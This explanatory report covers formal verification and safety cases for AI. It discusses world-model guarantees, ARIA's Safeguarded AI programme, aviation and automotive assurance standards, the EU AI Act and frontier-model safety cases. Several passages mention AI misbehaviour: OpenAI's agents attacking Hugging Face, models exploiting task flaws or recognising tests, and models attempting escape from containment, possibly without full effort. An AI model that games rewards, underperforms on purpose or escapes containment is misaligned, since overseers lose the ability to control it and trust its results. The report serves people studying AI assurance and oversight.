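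### What a conditional guarantee is worth

Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for allowing for errors in the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε in each of *n* steps, a specification that has been proved in the model holds in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

A year has 17,520 half-hours. If ε is one in 100,000, the frequency stays within its limit all year with a probability of at least 84 per cent. Raising this to 99 per cent requires an ε of about one in 1.7 million, or about one error a century. By the 3/*n* rule, establishing this by observation alone would take about 300 years of error-free records, so operators would also have to rely on other evidence, such as physics and tests of individual power stations.

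An AI that searches for the cheapest plan can also make errors in the model more likely to matter. If the model overestimates how quickly one type of battery responds, plans that rely on that battery will look cheap and safe, so the AI will tend to choose them. An error rate measured on human operators' plans may therefore underestimate the error rate on the AI's plans.

Monitoring can reveal some errors before they do harm. Suppose a small power station fails and the grid loses 0.3 gigawatts. According to the model, the frequency should fall by no more than 0.05 hertz per second, but operators measure 0.08. This means the turbines hold only about 94 gigawatt-seconds of energy, rather than the 150 assumed in the model. A loss of 1.5 gigawatts would then lower the frequency from 49.8 to 49.4 hertz in a second, which breaks the limit. Operators can tell from the small failure that the proof,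 though it contains no mistake, no longer applies to this grid.

Operators can't simply switch off a grid when this happens, so Dalrymple and colleagues want a trustworthy backup, like the safety controller in the Simplex architecture. In their example of a self-driving car, the backup relies on weaker assumptions than the main controller. For the grid, the backup could be an expensive plan with many more turbines running. They also suggest certifying an AI for a limited time, after which it must pass verification again or hand over control.

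However, a monitor can't test every assumption in advance. Small failures show how much energy the turbines store, but not whether a storm could disable two large power stations at once, so the first observation to contradict the 1.5-gigawatt limit might be a blackout.

### Physics, biology and missing data

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that strong guarantees against major AI threats are very unlikely in the near term. Dickson knows of no engineered system with a proof about its results in the physical world, although such proofs would be worth a lot of money. Engineers used formal verification to check the onboard software of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021, but the proof did not cover the landing itself or rule out a defective transistor in the computer. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20 per cent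 of the risk of failure in Mars missions to software, so a proof about the software wouldn't address the other 80 per cent.

Steve Omohundro replies that the lack of precedents is some evidence that such proofs are difficult, but that AI is increasing the need for them and the ability to produce them. Designers can also build new systems with verification in mind, as programmers already do. The lack of precedents is therefore a good reason to distrust promises of quick results, but it doesn't show that the proofs are impossible.

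Dickson's deeper objection is that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of formal rules. Omohundro disagrees about physics, arguing that the Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity together account for everything in ordinary experience. But nobody can calculate the behaviour of a power station from its particles. Engineers use equations for steel, steam and electricity that are based partly on measurements, so a Level 4 model is a distant goal for most machines.

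This defeats the strongest form of the proposal, at least for now. Tegmark wants harm to be "impossible according to the laws of physics", and no available proof about a complex machine comes close to that. Dalrymple and colleagues ask for less, since they also accept a limit on the probability of harm. They point out that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that better theory later reduced the failure rate to below 0.4 per cent per decade. Dickson could fairly call the engineers' calculations estimates, not guarantees, but those calculations still made bridges much safer.

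Safety is harder to prove in biology, where Tegmark and Omohundro have proposed DNA-making machines that come with a proof of safety. Dickson argues that software would have to simulate a human body for years to predict precisely what a new virus would do. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used tool for testing software, makes the same objection in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, estimating that the proposal would require a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

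Dalrymple and colleagues offer two versions of this idea. The modest version is a machine that provably can't make certain pathogens. If the specification is a list of forbidden sequences, the proof requires no model of the human body, though it doesn't cover dangerous sequences missing from the list. The ambitious version is an AI that verifies, for any sequence, that the risk of harmful uses stays below a set limit. Dickson's objection rules out the ambitious version for the foreseeable future, but not the modest one. It also applies to a proof that a chatbot never misinforms anyone, because the effect of an answer depends on who reads it and where they repeat it.

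Even a perfect set of rules would need data on the starting conditions. Dickson cites a project in which Google scientists mapped about a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge the problem in a footnote and propose inferring the missing facts from observations and allowing generously for uncertainty. This works for the grid, where operators can measure the frequency and assume a cautious value for the stored energy. For a brain, the range of possibilities would be so wide that almost no action could pass verification.

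Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This is a weak argument, since an AI might predict people well without anyone being able to extract a model that experts could audit. Their better answer is that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model states those assumptions explicitly so that a regulator can challenge them.

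### Would AI help in time, and which machine does the proof describe?

Dickson expected AI to help with proofs, but not with modelling until it was far more capable than human experts, which would be too late. Omohundro cited predictions that AI would prove theorems as well as people with PhDs by 2026. Omohundro's optimism about proofs has held up well, since agents now prove theorems about short programs for a dollar or two each. There is no comparable evidence that AI can produce trustworthy models of human bodies or societies, so Dickson's main point still stands.

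A proof about a physical machine also has to describe the actual machine. A buyer can't see whether the circuits in a DNA synthesiser match those in the proof, and someone who uses a chatbot over the internet can't tell which model is answering. Dickson concludes that such guarantees would require continuous physical inspection. Tegmark and Omohundro propose hardware that erases its secret keys when it detects tampering, so that an altered machine can no longer pass for the original. This could reduce the need for inspections, but someone would still have to check how the hardware was made. The need for these checks makes guarantees more expensive and harder to share, but doesn't rule them out.

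### "You've just moved it around a bit"

Hatfield-Dodds likes formal verification but thinks its supporters claim too much. One objection is that even a small language model has far too many parameters for verification tools to handle. That rules out a direct proof about the whole network, but not Dalrymple and colleagues' approach, in which the verifier can check each output instead. The grid's verifier, for example, checks the plan without examining the AI that wrote it.

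Hatfield-Dodds also objects that a world model only moves the problem, because developers then have to show that the model matches reality, and would rather they spent the time directly on working out what could go wrong. The objection is correct but incomplete. The grid's guarantee does depend entirely on a few assumptions about turbines, batteries and storms, but engineers can measure the turbines and test the batteries, whereas they can't inspect the intentions of a black-box AI. Moving the problem is useful when the new question is easier to answer than the old one, which is probably true for a power grid but probably not for a chatbot's influence on society.

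Some supporters of verification want AI to produce verified tools in place of generally capable AI agents, but Hatfield-Dodds expects machine learning to outperform such tools at many tasks. Someone could also turn a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the best next action and carrying out the answer. A proof about one company's system can't prevent this. Dalrymple and colleagues likewise accept that technical solutions are not enough unless people adopt them worldwide. These problems don't undermine the guarantee for an individual system, but they mean that verification alone can't make AI as a whole safe.

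### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest attempt to put these ideas into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple designed it and was its first director. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) describes the programme's original goal as a "gatekeeper", an AI that would keep other AI agents within agreed limits for a particular use. According to The Next Web (2024), ARIA intended to demonstrate the method in one field, such as balancing the electricity grid or managing supply chains, by the end of the programme. In the programme's first thesis, from early 2024, ARIA also aimed to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only through gatekeepers.

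The method was a research plan at that time and remained one a year later. The Singapore Consensus of 2025 treats strong guarantees for the most capable AI systems as a research priority, not as something developers can already obtain.

In November 2025 ARIA cancelled an £18 million competition that would have paid one non-profit organisation to develop the machine learning for gatekeepers. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that each new leading model over the previous year had been more capable than expected, and that many of the abilities ARIA had planned to pay for would probably soon arrive anyway. ARIA chose instead to expand its mathematical tools so that future AI models could use them.

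In January 2026 Dalrymple told the *Guardian* that the science needed to make advanced AI reliable was unlikely to arrive in time, given the economic pressure to move fast. He thought the next best option was to control and limit the damage.

Nora Ammann, who became the programme's director when Dalrymple moved to an advisory role, wrote its second thesis, from May 2026. Ammann confirms that the £18 million has gone to tools. One reason Ammann gives for concentrating on making society more resilient is that international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The planned tools include a common language for world models of very different systems, a database that stores a theorem only if it comes with a proof, and ways for people to audit specifications written with AI. The plan also includes runtime monitoring to check whether new observations still fit the world model.

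The first application is cybersecurity. In November 2025 Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration was a verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. This protection is urgently needed because AI is making attacks easier. DARPA's work on drones and helicopters had already shown that verified software can withstand skilled attackers. Choosing a firewall also avoids most of Dickson's objections, because its specification concerns messages, which engineers can describe exactly without modelling weather or human bodies. But success with a firewall would provide little evidence about whether world models are accurate enough to guarantee physical results. Ammann plans to extend the work to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools mature.

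So far the programme has produced more theory than practical results. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists mathematical projects on subjects such as probability and neural-network certificates, and some of these projects had closed by September 2026. As of 12 November, ARIA had not announced the teams from an earlier cybersecurity competition and was reviewing proposals for another. The winners will build software in eight-week cycles while a separate team attacks it. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027, which leaves little time for a demonstration on anything as complex as a power grid.

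## What evidence do regulators and developers accept that an AI system can be trusted?

Regulators have to decide whether to allow a system long before anyone has proved everything about it. In many safety-critical industries, developers support the decision with an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptable for a stated use. Engineers call an assurance case about safety a safety case. Bloomfield and Rushby describe three parts: claims about the system or its environment, evidence such as measurements and experiments, and an argument that leads step by step from the evidence to a single top-level claim.

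### A small case for the insulin pump

In one version of the invented pump, a neural network proposes each dose and a short verified program cuts any dose that breaks the limits. The top claim is that adults with type 1 diabetes who use the pump as instructed face no unacceptable risk from it. Engineers could support this with six sub-claims.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | What they still assume |
|---|---|---|
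| The dose limits suit these patients | Doctors' judgement, clinical trials | Future patients resemble those in the trials |
| The limiting program never lets a larger dose through | Machine-checked proof | The compiler and processor work correctly |
| The sensor's reading is close to the true glucose level | Comparison with blood samples | Patients replace the sensor on time |
| Within the limits, the network's doses control glucose well | Simulations, clinical trials | Meals and exercise are like those in the trials |
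| The pump detects a drifting sensor or a blocked tube | A runtime monitor, tested with deliberate faults | Somebody hears the alarm |
| The maker learns of problems after the sale | Field data from complaints and returned pumps | Patients report what goes wrong |

A proof of correctness supports only the claim about the limiting program. The other five claims depend on patients, equipment and the maker's procedures, so they need other evidence.

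All six sub-claims can be true while the top claim is false. Suppose a patient fills the pump with insulin of twice the usual strength. The program limits the dose to the volume that normally contains 5 units, but the patient receives 10. A reviewer therefore has to check each piece of evidence and also whether the sub-claims together are enough to support the top claim.

Safety cases exist for real pumps. Between 2005 and 2009, the FDA received about 56,000 reports of adverse events involving infusion pumps, which include insulin pumps. Its 2014 guidance on these devices recommends that manufacturers submit a safety case.

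### How other evidence makes a test worth more

Testing alone would take far too long to justify the claims that people make for airliners. It goes further when engineers already have good reasons to trust the system. Suppose those reasons justify 95 per cent confidence that it has no dangerous fault, and it then runs for *n* hours without failing. If it does have a fault, let λ be the failure rate that the fault causes. The probability that the system runs for another 10*n* hours is

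(0.95 + 0.05e^(−11λ*n*)) / (0.95 + 0.05e^(−λ*n*)).

Even for the worst possible λ, this is about 96 per cent. Someone who has no other evidence and treats all failure rates as equally plausible would have to put it at 1 in 11.

Bloomfield and Rushby use this tenfold multiplier to show how an aircraft type can enter service. The type needs to survive about a billion hours over its lifetime, but the few aircraft flying in the first year might need to survive only 100,000, which 10,000 hours of testing would support. Experience from the first year then supports the second, and so on.

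However, the test adds little more than one percentage point to the initial 95 per cent confidence, so if that initial confidence is unjustified, the final 96 per cent is too. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore doubt that systems with learned components can use this shortcut.

### Arguing against one's own case

Leveson criticised safety cases in 2011 because people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. An earlier accident in Afghanistan illustrates the problem. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people aboard died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft in the preceding years. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that a careful safety case would have exposed the danger of fuel leaking near a hot air duct. The people involved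 had already assumed that the Nimrod was safe because the type had flown for 30 years. When BAE Systems handed the work over, about 40 per cent of the hazards were still marked as open and another 30 per cent as unclassified.

Bloomfield and Rushby want the team that writes an assurance case to look for flaws in it before relying on it. In their Assurance 2.0 method, reviewers write down "defeaters", which are reasons why a claim might be false or a step in the argument might not follow. The team must refute each defeater with evidence, change the system, or record it as a risk that someone has knowingly accepted. For the pump, one defeater is that someone could load double-strength insulin, and a cartridge that fits only the right product would address it. The method helps only if somebody thinks of the defeater. The team may overlook the same problems when reviewing the case as when writing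 it, so outside reviewers have an advantage.

### Aircraft software

DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA published in 2011, is the usual basis for approving software on airliners. The number of objectives the software must meet depends on the worst effect a failure could have, with 71 for a catastrophic effect and 26 for a minor one. Developers must trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and trace all the code back to requirements.

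For the most critical software, tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. The Airbus at Warsaw extended its spoilers if both legs were compressed or if the wheels were turning fast enough. To test the left leg's condition under DO-178C, testers would set the wheels to slow and the right leg to compressed, then try the left leg both compressed and uncompressed. The test with the left leg uncompressed reproduces the nine seconds at Warsaw, and the software passes it by keeping the spoilers shut.

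A supplement, DO-333, allows developers to replace some reviews and tests with formal proof. The method must be sound, meaning that it never reports a property as proved when the property might be false, and developers must justify their assumptions. If they prove a property of the source code, they must also show that the compiler preserves it. They must still run some tests on the real hardware.

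Neural networks fit these rules badly. Nobody can trace one of a network's parameters to a requirement, and a single input can run every line of the code that does its arithmetic, so testing every line reveals little about the network's behaviour. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) addressed this by introducing "learning assurance" in a concept paper, whose second issue appeared in March 2024. Developers define the conditions in which the network will operate, show that their data cover those conditions, and keep the test data separate. They then estimate how well the network will handle new inputs and small disturbances. Network verifiers can supply proofs of robustness, but most of the evidence is empirical. The paper covers systems that assist people or work alongside them, but not networks that keep learning in service.

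### Road vehicles

ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electronics in cars, covers malfunctions such as a short circuit or a software bug. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the injuries could be, how often the situation arises and how easily the driver could control it. The standard recommends formal verification for software at the two highest ratings but does not require it.

A car can also injure someone when every part works as designed. Suppose a camera for automatic braking performs as its maker specified, but low sun behind a pedestrian washes out the picture and the car doesn't brake. Since nothing has malfunctioned, the hazard lies outside ISO 26262. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers these performance limits, along with gaps in the specification and foreseeable misuse, such as a driver falling asleep because the car keeps its lane. The standard applies Leveson's distinction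 between reliability and safety.

Engineers who follow ISO 21448 deal with known hazardous situations by redesigning the system or restricting its use. They search for unknown ones with simulations and road tests until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. That argument is largely statistical, so showing that serious failures are rare enough can take a very large amount of testing. ISO/PAS 8800, a preliminary standard from December 2024, extends ISO 21448 and the functional safety standard ISO 26262 to AI. Developers who follow it derive requirements for the network and its data from what the whole vehicle must do, look for gaps in the training data much as they would for faults in a part, and present the result as an assurance argument.

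### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act will bind developers but is much less specific than the engineering standards. AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk must reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and maintain it throughout their lifetime. Developers must declare the accuracy in the instructions for use. They must make the system as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for example with backups, and protect it against attacks such as poisoned training data or inputs designed to cause mistakes. If a system keeps learning after its sale, they must also limit the risk that its own biased outputs distort what it learns.

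The article sets no numerical threshold and does not require proof. European standards bodies are supposed to supply the detail, and a developer who follows the officially recognised standards is presumed to comply.

Article 15 does not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already subject to EU safety law. Cars and aircraft have their own legislation, so Article 15 will apply to them only through changes to that legislation.

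### Safety cases for frontier models

For frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, developers have largely decided for themselves what evidence is enough. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argued that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, and proposed safety cases as one way to do so. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a safety case as a defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. That context is hard to specify for a general-purpose model because nobody can list everything people will do with it, whereas one sentence was enough to describe who uses the insulin pump and for what.

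OpenAI adopted safety cases as a goal after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which it published on 28 September, says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star". It acknowledges that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power is hard because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

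The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* explains OpenAI's guidelines on training models to behave as intended, containing them and monitoring them. Under these guidelines, developers should avoid rewarding models for exploiting flaws in their tasks, and should stop training if a model recognises tests more often than a set limit. They should also record agents' actions in storage that nobody can alter, and have an alarm that automatically pauses a run. The guidelines do not cover the use of a finished model, inside or outside the company. They are also mostly a list of safeguards. To turn them into a safety case, OpenAI would have to argue that the safeguards together reduce the risk to a stated, acceptable level.

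OpenAI said by 18 November that it had introduced safety cases. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) also describes how the company trains its frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the containment. These tests resemble the search for defeaters. A successful escape is strong evidence of a weakness, but a failed attempt is weaker evidence that the containment is secure, especially if the attacking models did not make a full effort.

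### Who checks the evidence

| Rules | Formal evidence | Empirical evidence | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DO-178C and DO-333 | Can replace some tests | Tests, including some on the real hardware | Aviation authorities, partly through approved company staff |
| ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 | Recommended for some software | Fault tests, simulations, road tests, field data | An assessor independent of the project, possibly from the same company |
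| Article 15 | Not required | Measurements of accuracy and robustness | The developer for most listed uses, an outside body for many products |
| OpenAI's safety cases | Not among the main safeguards | Monitoring, attacks on the containment, tests of behaviour | OpenAI's advisory group and a committee of its foundation's board |

In July 2026, a United Nations scientific panel found that the companies building frontier AI models also largely design the safety evaluations, and called for standardised outside assessment as in aviation and pharmaceuticals, according to Business Standard's *Why United Nations wants stronger global oversight as AI evolves rapidly*. Aviation is an imperfect example, since Boeing employees acting on behalf of the US regulator did much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. Two of these aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

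In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the lack of independent verification of safety claims among ten gaps in the country's safeguards. The House of Commons committee published the report on 18 November. Developers had assured its members that they would not release unsafe models, but the companies apply different thresholds and judge for themselves whether they meet them. Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* sets out the remedy the committee proposes:

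- Ministers decide which risks are acceptable, with technical evidence from the government's AI Security Institute.
- Developers of designated high-risk systems have to substantiate their safety claims and give independent evaluators meaningful access.
- A new regulator, separate from the institute, can require independent verification, pause dangerous training and block a release.
- A material change in a system's capabilities, safeguards or use triggers a new assessment.

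These are recommendations, and the institute still depends on companies' voluntary cooperation. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, has taken up part of the idea. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists checks by independent experts as one of four guardrails he wants countries to agree on.

Outside evaluators are not necessarily independent. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) quotes Rif Saurous of the evaluation organisation METR, who told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that California has passed laws creating a framework for independent verification organisations and a public register of AI auditors. A panel of experts has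 since recommended that the state license these organisations and consider assigning evaluations to them, so that companies no longer choose their own evaluators.

Independent evaluators would report results more honestly, but their independence would not improve the tests. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, says it is very difficult to learn much from an evaluation about settings other than the one tested. Evaluators of frontier models also often have no requirements written beforehand to check a model against, as aviation inspectors do for a program, and may not be able to reproduce the developer's measurements.

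InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to cross an agreed capability threshold. The threshold would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity values are hard to compare between companies and don't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has published its own values, but it calculated them with internal code, so outsiders can't check them.
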